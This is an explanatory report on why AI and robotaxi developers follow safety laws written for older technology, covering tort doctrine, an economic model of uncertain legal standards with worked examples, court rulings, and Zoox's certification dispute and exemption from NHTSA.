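# AI developers' voluntary compliance with safety laws written for older technology

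## What it means to follow a safety law that may not apply

Anticipatory compliance means following a rule before it binds the firm, or while it is unclear whether it does. Firms in many industries do this, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) products often do it with a legacy regime, which is a body of safety or consumer-protection law written for a technology older than the product. For example, a robotaxi company may design its vehicle around standards that a government agency wrote for cars with drivers, or a chatbot company may handle conversations under a privacy law that Congress wrote for hospitals and insurers. The firm usually complies because it expects that a regulator will later apply the law to the product or that an injured person will sue.

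Compliance with a binding law is not voluntary, because the firm has no lawful alternative. A carmaker must install the required brakes, for example, because the United States Code's *Prohibitions on manufacturing, selling, and importing noncomplying motor vehicles and equipment* forbids anyone to sell a new vehicle unless it meets the applicable safety standards and carries a certification that it does.

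Anticipatory compliance also differs from keeping a pledge. Several AI companies publish their own policies on how they will test a model or when they would hold back its release, and each company can interpret and rewrite its own policy. Outsiders write a legacy safety law, and there is usually a record of court decisions and agency letters about its meaning, so someone outside the company can check whether it has complied. The distinction is less clear in court. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, warned that plaintiffs may recast a company's public language about best practice as a duty that the company imposed on itself and then failed to meet. In this respect, a company that advertises its compliance with an old statute has also made a pledge.

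### Where a rule can stand in relation to a new product

Legal scholars have classified the problems that new technology creates for old law in several ways. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, distinguished four: a technology may need a law of its own, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, an existing rule may cover too much or too little, and a rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true. Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, distinguished doubts about whether a law applies, whether it can still achieve its aim, and which institution should decide. These distinctions matter to a firm because a rule can clearly bind it and still do little for safety. A firm deciding whether to comply has to start with the rule's legal status, and there are four possibilities.

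A safety rule may be binding even though it was written for older technology. Every vehicle sold in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) unless the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which issues them, grants an exemption. These standards require windshield wipers and defrosters, which give a human driver a clear view, even on a vehicle with no place for a human driver. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes many of the standards as "written decades ago for human-driven vehicles". A manufacturer can still choose whether to fit the wipers, ask for an exemption, petition for a change in the standard, or argue that the standard does not apply to its design. Robotaxi makers such as Zoox and Tesla have had to choose among these options.

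It may be unclear whether an older law covers a new technology. In 1859 a California court had to decide whether a telegraph company was enough like the postal service to count as a common carrier, a legal category with fixed duties to customers. Crootof and Ard, who give this example, point out that people can frame such a question as a choice between existing categories or as a gap that calls for new law. Each side tends to pick the framing that suits the result it wants. A firm that follows the doubtful rule has answered the question for itself. If enough firms do the same, their compliance practices may come to define what courts and regulators take the law to require, a process called legal endogeneity.

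Sometimes the law clearly does not apply, and this is when a firm is freest to choose whether to follow it and when its motives are most interesting. The maker of Woebot, a mental-health chatbot, chose to handle users' data according to the US medical privacy law, which binds health-care providers, insurers and their contractors but not a consumer app that deals with none of them.

A rule may also be proposed but not yet in force. A US developer of driverless cars that now prepares a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe) is acting ahead of American law. The United States voted in June 2026 for a global regulation whose draft called for a safety case, but no Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard yet requires one. Acting on a proposal is risky because it may never become law. *Follow the Pipeline*, which tracks US federal rulemaking since 1995, counts 41,000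 proposed rules, of which only two-thirds became final, after two years on average. Firms more exposed to pending proposals lobbied more, built up cash and cut capital investment. These are ways of preparing for a rule, and they don't show how often firms comply with one early.

### The legal terms

US vehicle law contains most of the relevant legal instruments. A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, ranks highest. Under the statute, an agency makes rules that are also legally binding. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) makes rules by publishing a proposal, taking public comments and issuing a final text. In a guide to its powers, NHTSA describes rulemaking as the tool with the broadest reach and generally the slowest.

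Guidance is an agency's published, nonbinding view of what the law requires or what firms should do. For example, NHTSA's chief counsel answers manufacturers' questions in letters of interpretation. These letters are the agency's quickest tool, but they cannot change the substance of a rule, and NHTSA states that they "do not have the force and effect of law". Manufacturers still have good reason to heed them because NHTSA also opens investigations.

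The United States relies on self-certification for new vehicles, which means the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets the applicable standards and NHTSA does not approve it before sale. The United States Code's *Certification of compliance* requires the manufacturer to make this declaration to the dealer at delivery. The maker of an unusual vehicle is therefore the first to judge what an old standard means for it. NHTSA then picks vehicles to test, and it can order a recall for a dangerous defect even where no standard covers the technology.

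An exemption is a regulator's permission to depart from a binding rule, usually with conditions and limits. According to NHTSA's guide, exemptions for vehicles on sale last two or three years and can be renewed. On most grounds, an exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Under the guide, inconvenience is not a ground for exemption, and a firm that wants a longer or larger departure should petition to change the rule.

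*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) defines a standard as simply an agreed way of doing something. Industry standards come from outside government, and volunteer committees of engineers, academics and officials write many of them under bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). They are voluntary until a law, contract or membership condition makes them compulsory.

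A legislature can also reward compliance without demanding it, through a safe harbour that protects a firm from liability if it follows a named standard. Texas has enacted something close to this for AI. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* explains that a developer there has a defence if it complies with the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, or with another recognised framework. California asks the largest developers only to disclose whether and how far they use such standards. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a firm meets its requirements if it follows "harmonised" standards, which European standards bodies write at the EU's request. But *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the sector-specific standards needed to put the Act into practice have not yet been adopted.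 All these provisions refer to new frameworks for AI, so they offer no comparable promise of protection to a developer that follows an old product law instead.

Following a safety law that may not apply to it may help a developer in a lawsuit. Negligence is the failure to take reasonable care, and a person injured by that failure can claim damages. The standard of care is the caution a reasonable person would have used in the circumstances, and a court or jury decides afterward whether the defendant met it. An industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care, but a court can find that the custom itself falls short. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without radio receivers missed a storm warning, and their owners pointed out that the industry had no custom of carrying radios. Judge Learned Hand held them negligent anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly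 lagged" in taking up a useful device.

The same holds for written standards. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported cases on technology and found that compliance is "almost never conclusive", while failure to comply is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Breaking a safety statute is more serious. According to Lawfare, an online legal publication, courts often treat the breach as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Fryc, by contrast, describes even voluntary frameworks as turning into de facto legal requirements. Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their sample is small, but it shows what judges did, and it supports a more modest view than Fryc's.

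Courts also ask whom a standard addresses. US workplace-safety rules, for instance, bind employers but also come up in suits against machine manufacturers, which Hurwitz and Lu treat as the classic point of conflict. A firm that follows an inapplicable law can therefore hope to use its compliance as evidence of care, but should not count on more than that.

### The case for old rules and the case against them

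Defenders of old safety rules argue that the rules record how people got hurt. In the nineteenth century, American courts judged railway accidents without any formal code. Trade associations then drew up standards for couplers, brakes and signals, Congress put such standards into federal law, and courts came to treat them as a minimum standard of reasonable conduct. Hurwitz and Lu find a similar sequence in cars and medicines, where accidents expose a weakness, lawsuits publicise it, the industry writes down a better practice, and that practice becomes law. Committees are writing standards for AI before many accidents have happened, whereas a developer that borrows rules from an older field at least gets rules based on past injuries.

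Following an old rule voluntarily could also restrain a firm before anyone is hurt, while legislators write new rules. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan observes that developers of the most capable general-purpose models face little regulation before release, so for now they are governed mainly by negligence law. He warns that the threat of lawsuits may discourage these developers from investigating and disclosing risks. However, he concludes that governments urgently need new rules for frontier AI, and he does not show that old ones would be adequate.

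Critics answer that this experience comes from a different kind of machine. Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, uses vehicle standards to explain the difficulty. A Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard must rest on objective tests set out in advance, and an automated car can easily pass a test that its designers know about. The car's characteristic danger is an unexpected situation missing from its training data, which a fixed test leaves out. A firm could therefore meet every such standard, at some expense, without reducing its main hazard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds a related mismatch in Europe, where product-safety methods assume that an inspector can determine a product's relevant properties when it goes on the market, but AI agents can change afterward.

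Critics also fear lock-in, in which a rule or standard persists because it has become hard to change, even though a better one exists. Crootof and Ard argue that people value a settled rule even when it fits badly, and that the choice of rule shapes how engineers later develop the technology, so the product comes to fit the rule. In their starkest example, treaties of 1930 and 1936 held submarines to the rules for surface warships, which had to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's passengers and crew before sinking it. A submarine had no room to take them aboard. Navies widely ignored the requirement in the Second World War, but it still formally binds the treaty parties.

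Part of this disagreement comes from people having different kinds of old law in mind. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) shares the worry about rules that freeze early designs, but he defends the general principles of negligence, contract and fraud, which are very old and need no updating because they don't refer to any particular technology. He objects to rules tailored to a particular technology. Most legacy regimes that AI developers follow are tailored in this way, so his argument counts against them despite their age.

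Both sides can also be right about different clauses of the same code. Seat belts protect passengers whoever or whatever is driving, but wipers on a driverless car protect nobody. Lock-in is not inevitable, either. In March 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the wiper and defroster requirements for automated vehicles without manual controls. Reaching that point took a long time, and in late July 2026 the agency was still describing the change as a proposal.

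### Four questions for each case

General arguments will not settle the matter, so it makes sense to put the same questions to every product.

We learn much more about voluntary behaviour from a company that passes up an available exemption, or follows a law that plainly does not cover it, than from one that must meet a binding standard to sell its product. Legal status is only a partial guide to how much choice a company had, because a customer, an insurer or an investor may insist on a rule that no regulator would enforce.

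An old rule fits a new product to the extent that complying with it reduces harm from that product. Fit is best judged provision by provision, by asking what injury each provision was meant to prevent and whether the new product can cause it. It is equally important to check whether the product has a serious hazard that the rule doesn't cover.

A certificate shows that a firm met a rule, but showing that people were better off requires figures on injuries or, in payments law, on financial losses. Even when those figures are good, it is hard to tell whether the rule was responsible, because a careful firm might have had the same record without it. For many AI products, there is little evidence of this kind.

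Whether the rule could later be dropped depends only partly on the law as written. An agency may have the power to amend a standard but take decades to use it. A firm that began complying voluntarily may find it hard to stop because rivals have copied it, contracts now refer to the old rule, and a court has started to treat the practice as ordinary care.

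## Why a firm complies before it must

An AI developer that does not know how a court will apply an old safety law to its product can lower its chance of losing a lawsuit by taking extra care. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), Calfee and Craswell worked out when legal uncertainty leads a profit-seeking firm to take extra care and when it makes the firm careless. Later writers usually cite the journal version, Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

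### The Craswell and Calfee model

A firm chooses a level of risk, x. In one of the paper's examples, the firm is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. It gains by running more trains or spending less on spark arresters, and its neighbours bear the cost. B(x) is the firm's benefit and L(x) is the expected harm to other people. Both rise with x, but each further unit of risk brings the firm less than the one before. Society does best at the level x* where one more unit of risk would add exactly as much harm as benefit:

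B′(x*) = L′(x*)

The prime mark denotes the rate at which a quantity changes as x rises.

Suppose the law limits risk to x* and the firm knows this. If the firm exceeds the limit, it pays for all the harm it causes; otherwise it pays nothing. The firm will choose exactly x*, because taking less risk would give up benefits that cost it nothing, and each unit of risk above x* would add more in damages than it earns.

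Now suppose that the firm must choose before it learns where the limit is. F(x) is the chance that the limit turns out to lie below x, which is also the chance that a court holds the firm liable. The firm maximises its expected payoff:

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x)

If it raises x slightly, the payoff changes by

P′(x) = B′(x) − F(x)L′(x) − F′(x)L(x)

The firm gains a little more benefit. It may have to pay for a little more harm, and it also becomes slightly more likely to have to pay for all of it. To find out which way the firm will move from the social optimum, evaluate this expression at x* and replace B′(x*) with L′(x*), since the two are equal there:

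P′(x*) = [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

The first term is the extra harm that the firm expects to escape paying for, which encourages it to take more risk. The second is the added chance of liability multiplied by the whole bill, which encourages it to take less. The firm over-complies, meaning that it takes more care than would be best for society, when

F′(x*)L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*)

Calfee and Craswell show that a firm that cares only about its average profit may over-comply even when courts are equally likely to err in either direction. A firm that dislikes risk has a stronger incentive to over-comply. The incentive is weaker for a firm with too few assets to pay a large award, a problem that Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, discusses in relation to the developers of the most capable AI models.

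Over-compliance depends on the sudden jump in liability at the limit. Imagine that a firm over the limit z pays only for the harm above it, L(x) − L(z). A small violation then costs only a small amount, so the firm gains little by making sure that it avoids one. The term F′(x)L(x) drops out of the calculation, which leaves

P′(x*) = [1 − F(x*)]L′(x*)

If a negligent firm pays only for the harm beyond what a compliant firm would have caused, it never over-complies, and it takes too much risk if it has any chance of escaping liability. Courts can limit damages this way when they know how much harm a compliant firm would have caused. After an accident they often don't know, because more care would only have made the accident less likely. Calfee and Craswell note that courts then sometimes charge a negligent firm for the whole accident, so its liability jumps once it falls short of the standard.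 Many injuries from AI products would be accidents of this kind, so this jump matters for their developers.

### A worked example

This illustration adds to the model the chance, q, that a court or regulator applies the old regime to the product at all. The firm's expected payoff becomes B(x) − qF(x)L(x).

Let x be the speed of a delivery robot in metres per second. The firm's annual benefit, in thousands of dollars, is B = 100x − 25x², and the expected harm to pedestrians is L = 50x. The socially optimal speed satisfies 100 − 50x = 50, so x* = 1. An old law on powered carts may apply. If it does, the court will set a speed limit between 0.5 and 1.5, with every value equally likely.

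Within the range, F(x) = x − 0.5. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives

x = (100 + 25q) / (50 + 100q)

| Chance that the regime applies (q) | Speed the firm chooses | Net benefit to society (B − L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 24.3 |
| 2/3 | 1.00 | 25.0 |
| 1/2 | 1.13 | 24.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 9.0 |

If the firm is sure that the cart law applies, it over-complies and runs the robot at 0.83. At x*, the two sides of the inequality are 1 × 50 and 0.5 × 50, so the risk of paying full damages outweighs the chance of escaping liability. If damages covered only the harm above the limit, the firm would choose 1.25.

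At q = 2/3 the two incentives happen to cancel. At q = 0.2 the formula gives a speed of 1.5, the top of the range, but the firm does better by going faster and accepting that it will be liable whenever the law applies. Its payoff is then 100x − 25x² − 10x, which is highest at x = 1.80. When q falls below about 0.30, the firm switches from respecting the law to disregarding it, and its chosen speed jumps from 1.34 to 1.70.

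In this example, society loses little when the firm over-complies and a great deal when it disregards the limit. A lower q affects the firm's decision in the same way as lower damages. A firm that sees one chance in three that the old law applies, but expects an award of twice the harm, will behave as if q were 2/3 and the award equaled the harm. A large enough award can therefore make a firm careful about a law that probably does not cover it. But when q is zero, because the law plainly does not apply and no court would use it even as a guide, a firm that complies must have a motive other than fear of liability under that law.

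### When the rule measures something other than harm

In the example so far, a slower robot is safer and more likely to be legal. Suppose instead that the old cart law requires a handbrake within reach of an attendant. The robot has no attendant, so the handbrake prevents no injuries, but fitting one makes the firm look responsible and lowers its chance of liability.

If p is that chance, which no longer depends on speed, the firm maximises 100x − 25x² − 50px by choosing a speed of x = 2 − p. If the handbrake reduces p from 0.5 to 0.2, the firm raises the robot's speed from 1.5 to 1.8, and expected harm rises from 75 to 90. The net benefit to society falls from 18.75 to 9, even before counting the cost of the brake. Although nobody will ever pull the handbrake, the firm would pay up to $24,750 a year for it, because its own payoff rises from 56.25 to 81.

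Complying with a badly fitting rule can therefore waste money and also weaken the firm's reason to deal with the real hazard. How much it weakens that reason depends on how much credit courts give the firm for the handbrake. The example leaves out reputation and other laws, which may also keep the speed down.

### How unclear law affects firms

Laboratory evidence gives some support to the idea that uncertainty can either increase or reduce compliance. In Hoeppner and Lyhs's *Behavior Under Vague Standards* (2016), participants chose an activity level under a legal limit that varied more or less widely. They over-complied when the limit varied a little, but began to under-comply as the variation grew. This fits the model, in which a small increase in care gives little extra protection when the limit varies widely. However, the participants were responding to abstract payoffs, not running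 companies.

Raskolnikov (2017), in *Probabilistic Compliance*, argues that clearer law tends to lead firms to adopt more compliant positions. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2026), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, defend some vagueness because a single known standard leads people to take the same level of care even when their costs of care differ. Uncertainty leads them to take different levels of care, which improves the incentives of those with unusually high or low costs but worsens the incentives of those in the middle. This matters for an old law that may cover both a small sidewalk robot and a heavy truck.

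Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, asked whether a firm is better or worse off when the law is unclear. In their main case, enforcement is targeted, meaning a regulator is more likely to act the further a firm falls short of what the law requires. Their example is a livestock farm that must avoid becoming a "significant" polluter without knowing what the regulator will consider significant. If the law requires effort a and the farm makes effort e, the chance of enforcement is a − e when the farm falls short and zero otherwise.

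Suppose the farm captures 50% of its waste and knows the law requires 60%, which gives it a 0.1 chance of facing enforcement. Now suppose the requirement is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. The average requirement is still 60%, but the chance of enforcement is zero in the first case and 0.3 in the second, or 0.15 on average. Exceeding the lax requirement gains the farm nothing to offset the greater risk from missing the strict one. Baker and Raskolnikov prove that widening the uncertainty in this way, without changing the average, always leaves the firm worse off. This also holds if fines, rather than the chance of enforcement, increase with the shortfall. The firm may respond by taking more care or less, so the result does not mean that safety will improve.

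The desire for legal clarity helps explain why companies sometimes ask for rules that seem to be against their interests. Baker and Raskolnikov cite a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, in which three-quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clearer guidance on acceptable tax planning. An AI developer might accept an old and inconvenient safety code for the same reason, since the code at least has a text and a history of interpretation. But complying gives the developer clarity only if regulators and courts agree that the old code is the right test.

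A firm's preference for clear law reverses if it needs permission before it acts and the regulator is cautious, approving only proposals that easily meet the standard. Vagueness helps such a firm because a lenient reading of the law gets its proposal approved, while a strict reading and an extremely strict one both lead to refusal. It may therefore want an old law left vague, while a firm that certifies its own products may want the same law clarified. Uncertainty about how often inspectors visit, or about fines that vary for reasons unrelated to the firm's conduct, makes no difference to a firm that cares only about its average outcome.

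### Motives outside the model

Some manufacturers comply with laws that no court would apply to them, and fear of having to pay damages explains little of this. The trade publication *In Compliance Magazine* notes that a company may consider the safety requirements of countries where it sells nothing, if it thinks they set a minimum standard it wants to meet.

One reason to comply early is to avoid redesigning the product later. Suppose compliance costs c if the firm builds it in now and R if it has to rebuild the product after the rule takes effect. Leaving lawsuits aside, early compliance is cheaper on average if c is less than R multiplied by the chance that the rule will bind. In *Follow the Pipeline*, two-thirds of proposed US federal rules became final. At that rate, early compliance is cheaper on average if rebuilding would cost more than one and a half times as much as building compliance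 in now. Firms therefore have more reason to comply early with rules about a vehicle's frame or a robot's joints, which are expensive to change, and more reason to wait on rules about software or paperwork. Waiting also has some value because the final text may differ from the proposal.

A firm may also hope to influence the coming rule. Regulators drafting requirements for a new product need to know what is feasible and what it costs, and a company already working to the old standard can tell them. It will recommend a rule that its product meets. If rivals copy its practice, the firm may also shape the law through legal endogeneity, the process by which courts and regulators come to accept an industry's common practices as compliance.

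Making the old rule compulsory can hurt competitors more than it hurts the firm that already complies. If a certification costs $10 million whatever the size of the business, that is $10 per product for a company that sells a million of them and $1,000 per product for one that sells ten thousand. The larger company might support the requirement even if it did nothing for safety. This motive is hard to prove, because a firm that wants to burden its rivals and a firm that believes in the rule will both lobby for it.

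Buyers and insurers can demand compliance when no regulator does. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, writes that insurers can control their customers' behaviour by refusing cover, making it conditional on particular standards, or charging riskier customers more, and that some have lobbied governments for stricter regulation. An old standard is convenient for an insurer because auditors already know how to check it. But Trout also acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risk to win business, or encouraged customers to avoid liability through box-checking. An insurer cares about the claims it will have to pay, so it may have good reason to reward a useless safeguard if it impresses juries.

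The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but in practice the people who want safety work done have to persuade the people who control the budget. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI products. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI work, such as testing for bias or protecting privacy, a lower priority than other development. Practitioners often respond by citing laws already in force, such as Europe's data protection regulation, and laws still on the way, such as the EU's AI Act, to present the work as a condition of doing business. This argument is especially effective in organisations with strong legal and compliance departments. Teams also found it easier to get support for making their systems explainable once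 customers had asked for it.

An old law can help a safety team even if the company's lawyers doubt that it applies, because it gives the team an external reason to ask for staff and time. The evidence comes mostly from interviews with practitioners and rarely shows what happened to the product afterwards. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and writes documents that satisfy a regulator but leave its practices unchanged. Most of the studies also predate the spread of generative AI in industry or do not focus on it.

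### What compliance buys in court

A firm unsure whether an old safety regulation covers its product has a legal reason to comply. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, breaking a safety regulation that applies is negligence in itself, so a firm that ignores the rule could lose its case if the court decides that the rule applies. Compliance avoids that risk, but is not a sufficient defense on its own.

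Congress took the same position on vehicles. Under the U.S. Code, meeting a federal motor vehicle safety standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law", the law that judges develop through their decisions. The main exception is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides a state-law claim. Defendants typically raise it in cases about prescription drugs and vehicle defects, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers. Federal statutes govern the products in those cases, and a developer could hardly claim pre-emption under a statute that does not cover its product.

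In some courts, the jury may never hear that a product complied with safety rules. Michael Sullivan was badly injured when the platform of a six-foot mobile scaffold collapsed beneath him. He sued the manufacturer and the retailer under strict liability, which makes a seller responsible for a dangerously defective product however careful it was. The defendants' expert was ready to testify that the scaffold met federal workplace-safety regulations and an industry standard, but the trial judge excluded the evidence. When jurors asked to inspect the scaffold, defence counsel covered its certification labels with exhibit stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the result in *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Justice Mundy, 2023). The lower appeal court had reasoned that compliance shows how much care a manufacturer took, which is irrelevant if the product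 is unsafe anyway.

Pennsylvania is in a minority on this, and Texas leans strongly the other way. A Texas statute presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met the applicable federal safety standards, although the injured person can try to rebut the presumption. Sarah Milburn was paralysed in a rollover crash in which the detachable, ceiling-mounted seat belt of a 2011 Honda Odyssey failed to restrain her properly. The Texas Supreme Court threw out her award of nearly $26 million by seven votes to two because the belt's design met federal rules (Elliott, *SCOTX Reverses Jury's $26 Million Verdict for Woman Paralyzed in Minivan Crash*, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby that had urged the court to set a high bar for plaintiffs, summarised the ruling as holding that proof of a design defect is not enough to defeat the presumption. One way to defeat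 it is to show that the federal standards themselves "were inadequate to protect the public from unreasonable risks". Justice Blacklock, who quoted this test in *American Honda Motor Co. v. Milburn*, thought that the statute left this judgment to juries.

Even Texas offers little to a firm that follows an old law voluntarily. For compliance to help the firm there, the standard must be mandatory and must have applied to the product when the company made it, according to the law firm Gerstle Snelson. A developer that follows a rule written for something else would not seem to meet those conditions, however faithfully it complies. It may also face a deception claim if it falsely advertises compliance.

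The developer can still offer its compliance as ordinary evidence. *Evidence of Compliance* (Wittlin, 2024) identifies several reasons such evidence might be relevant, and some apply better than others to a rule written for a different technology. Compliance may show that the company behaved reasonably, which helps in a negligence case and can be true of a firm that looked for a suitable code when none applied. It may also serve as something like expert opinion, on the theory that an agency has already weighed the product's dangers against its benefits, but that argument is weak if the agency was considering a different product. Finally, compliance may point to a particular fact on which the agency relied. If engineers measured how much force breaks a finger, their figure is as relevant to a robot's gripper as to the machine they studied.

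## Robotaxis and vehicle standards written for human drivers

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) bind every manufacturer, including those that build driverless cars. A robotaxi developer therefore has less freedom than a chatbot maker deciding whether to voluntarily follow a medical privacy law. It can still choose how to interpret the standards, because many of them assume a human driver who sits in the front seat, uses hand and foot controls, and watches the road.

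Developers have dealt with these provisions in three ways. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses cars with a steering wheel and pedals. The delivery company Nuro and the carmaker General Motors (GM) left out equipment that the standards require and asked NHTSA for an exemption. Amazon's Zoox, and later Tesla, left out the driving controls and certified that their vehicles complied anyway.

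### What the brake-pedal rule is for

FMVSS 135, the standard for brakes on light vehicles, requires that the service brakes, which slow a car in ordinary driving, "be activated by means of a foot control." Read literally, this rules out any car without a brake pedal. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), NHTSA reminded Tesla that a manufacturer cannot certify compliance with this provision unless the vehicle has a foot-operated service brake.

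The braking standard sets stopping distances to make sure that cars can stop in time. A human driver applies the brakes with a pedal, but a computer can apply them electronically, and engineers can then measure how far the car travels before it stops. In June 2026, NHTSA proposed amending the standard so that a vehicle designed never to have a human driver would no longer need hand or foot controls for its brakes. It would still have to stop within the same distances, under a different test procedure.

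The pedal may also let passengers intervene in an emergency, which a stopping test does not measure. Condon (2026) points out in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* that passengers in a car without manual controls cannot take over in an emergency. A company that interprets the rule by its purpose should be able to explain what replaces the pedal in that situation.

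Even the amended standard would not cover the main hazard of a driverless car. A braking test shows that the car stops when its computer applies the brakes, but the computer may fail to detect a child running into the road. NHTSA acknowledged this limit in its proposal and said it was developing separate requirements for how automated vehicles behave in real traffic.

### Keeping the controls or asking to leave them out

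Waymo avoids the problem by using vehicles with conventional controls. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes that Zoox's vehicles need a federal approval that Waymo's current fleet does not, and that Waymo dominates the US market. A passenger in the back seat has little use for the pedals, as with the handbrake on the delivery robot in the earlier example, but having them means Waymo needs no exemption and faces no cap on its fleet. It is hard to know how much the law influenced this choice, because a company that fits sensors to an existing car model gets the pedals with the car.

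A company that wants to leave out required equipment can apply for a temporary exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. It must show that its case fits one of four statutory grounds, and NHTSA must find that the exemption would serve the public interest and the objectives of the vehicle safety law.

In February 2020, Nuro became the first developer of an automated vehicle to obtain an exemption from federal vehicle safety standards, about 16 months after it applied. Its R2 was a small delivery vehicle with no room for people and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. NHTSA allowed Nuro to omit side mirrors and a conventional windshield, and to deploy up to 5,000 of the vehicles over two years. This was a relatively easy case, because federal law sets few requirements for low-speed vehicles and the R2 had no occupants to protect.

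GM had a harder time with the Origin, a passenger shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals that its subsidiary Cruise planned to run as a robotaxi. According to InsideEVs, Cruise sought an exemption in 2022 but never received it. GM stopped work on the Origin in 2024 and, according to CBT News, cited regulatory uncertainty as a factor. A company has reason to blame its regulator for an abandoned project, so GM's explanation is weak evidence that the wait was decisive. But the case does show that a developer could follow the official procedure for two years and get no answer.

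### How Zoox certified a car without a driver's seat

Zoox decided not to ask for an exemption. Its vehicle has four inward-facing seats, can travel in either direction and has no driving controls. On 30 June 2022 Zoox attached a label to the vehicle certifying that it met all applicable FMVSS, and announced the certification in July. On 6 September NHTSA sent the company a Special Order, a legal demand for information, asking for the basis of the certification.

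In its reply, Zoox (2022) said it had classified the vehicle as a passenger car, listed the standards for passenger cars and checked which of their requirements applied to its design. It assessed 20 standards using NHTSA's published test procedures exactly as written, and four more after minor adjustments. For another three, it devised its own way of applying the controls and left the rest of the test unchanged. Zoox also hired many of the laboratories that NHTSA uses. By this account, the absence of a driver made little or no difference to the testing for 24 of the 27 standards.

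Where a standard seemed to require a particular piece of hardware or a manual control, Zoox asked why NHTSA had adopted the requirement and whether its vehicle met the same safety need in another way. The company pointed out that the statute defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for "performance", which suggests that NHTSA should specify what a car must achieve and leave the design to manufacturers.

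Zoox also cited occasions when NHTSA had read its rules flexibly. In 1999 the agency considered a hybrid car with a start/stop system that broke the literal wording of the 1968 transmission standard. NHTSA said it would rewrite the standard and, until then, interpret it in a way that served its purpose and allowed the new design. In 2016, under a different standard that required the "service brake to be depressed", it accepted a system in which the vehicle applied the brake itself.

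These precedents support interpreting a rule by its purpose, but in each of them NHTSA issued the interpretation in a letter, whereas Zoox had reinterpreted the standards on its own authority. Zoox also relied on NHTSA's 2020 statement that a manufacturer acting with reasonable care may certify a vehicle even if the agency cannot carry out the exact test procedure on it. That statement helps if a test calls for someone to press a pedal that the car lacks, but not much if the standard itself requires the pedal.

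### From the audit to the first exemption

NHTSA opened an audit of the certification, which then concerned one vehicle, on 3 March 2023 (NHTSA, 2023). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that three NHTSA employees went to a Zoox facility in Las Vegas in 2024 with calipers, a ruler, scales and masking tape. They recorded apparent violations of eight standards, including the lack of brake pedals, rear-view mirrors, windshield wipers and defoggers. NHTSA sent Zoox the inspection report in December 2024.

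The four missing items the newspaper names are all aids for a human driver. Their absence doesn't indicate how well the car would protect passengers in a collision or how well its software drives. NHTSA had good grounds for its literal reading, but enforcing it here would have done little for safety.

Zoox never conceded the legal argument. When it applied for an exemption in June 2025, it maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith under a "reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, and said it was applying to resolve the matter (Zoox, 2025). In a footnote, it suggested that NHTSA could settle the question by issuing an interpretation, but acknowledged that the agency considered an exemption the only way. An interpretation would have suited Zoox better because it would have confirmed the company's reading without imposing a fleet limit or an end date.

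NHTSA's exemption programme had long let companies use noncompliant vehicles for research and demonstrations, but in practice it covered only imports. Between 2016 and 2024, NHTSA exempted 347 imported automated vehicles. In April 2025 it opened the programme to vehicles built in the United States. Zoox applied on 5 June and on 4 August became the first company to receive an exemption under the programme for an American-built vehicle.

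In its letter to Zoox, NHTSA (2025) attached 28 conditions to the exemption. Zoox had to cover or remove every statement that its vehicles complied with all applicable Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and display a notice that they were exempt from some. It could not charge fares. It could run at most 50 of the vehicles at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met with the agency. NHTSA limited speeds to 25 miles per hour in San Francisco and 45 in the county that includes Las Vegas, and it barred the vehicles from the road in heavy rain, thick fog or strong wind.

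Passengers could not brake, but some of the conditions partly made up for the missing pedal by requiring that someone outside the car be able to intervene. A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over, and Zoox had to have staff available to go to a stranded vehicle and move it.

NHTSA closed the audit on the day it granted the exemption. In its closing summary, NHTSA (2025) called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its vehicles when it could have sought an exemption. The summary records no fine. The audit covered 64 vehicles by the time it closed, so Zoox had built a small fleet during its dispute with NHTSA.

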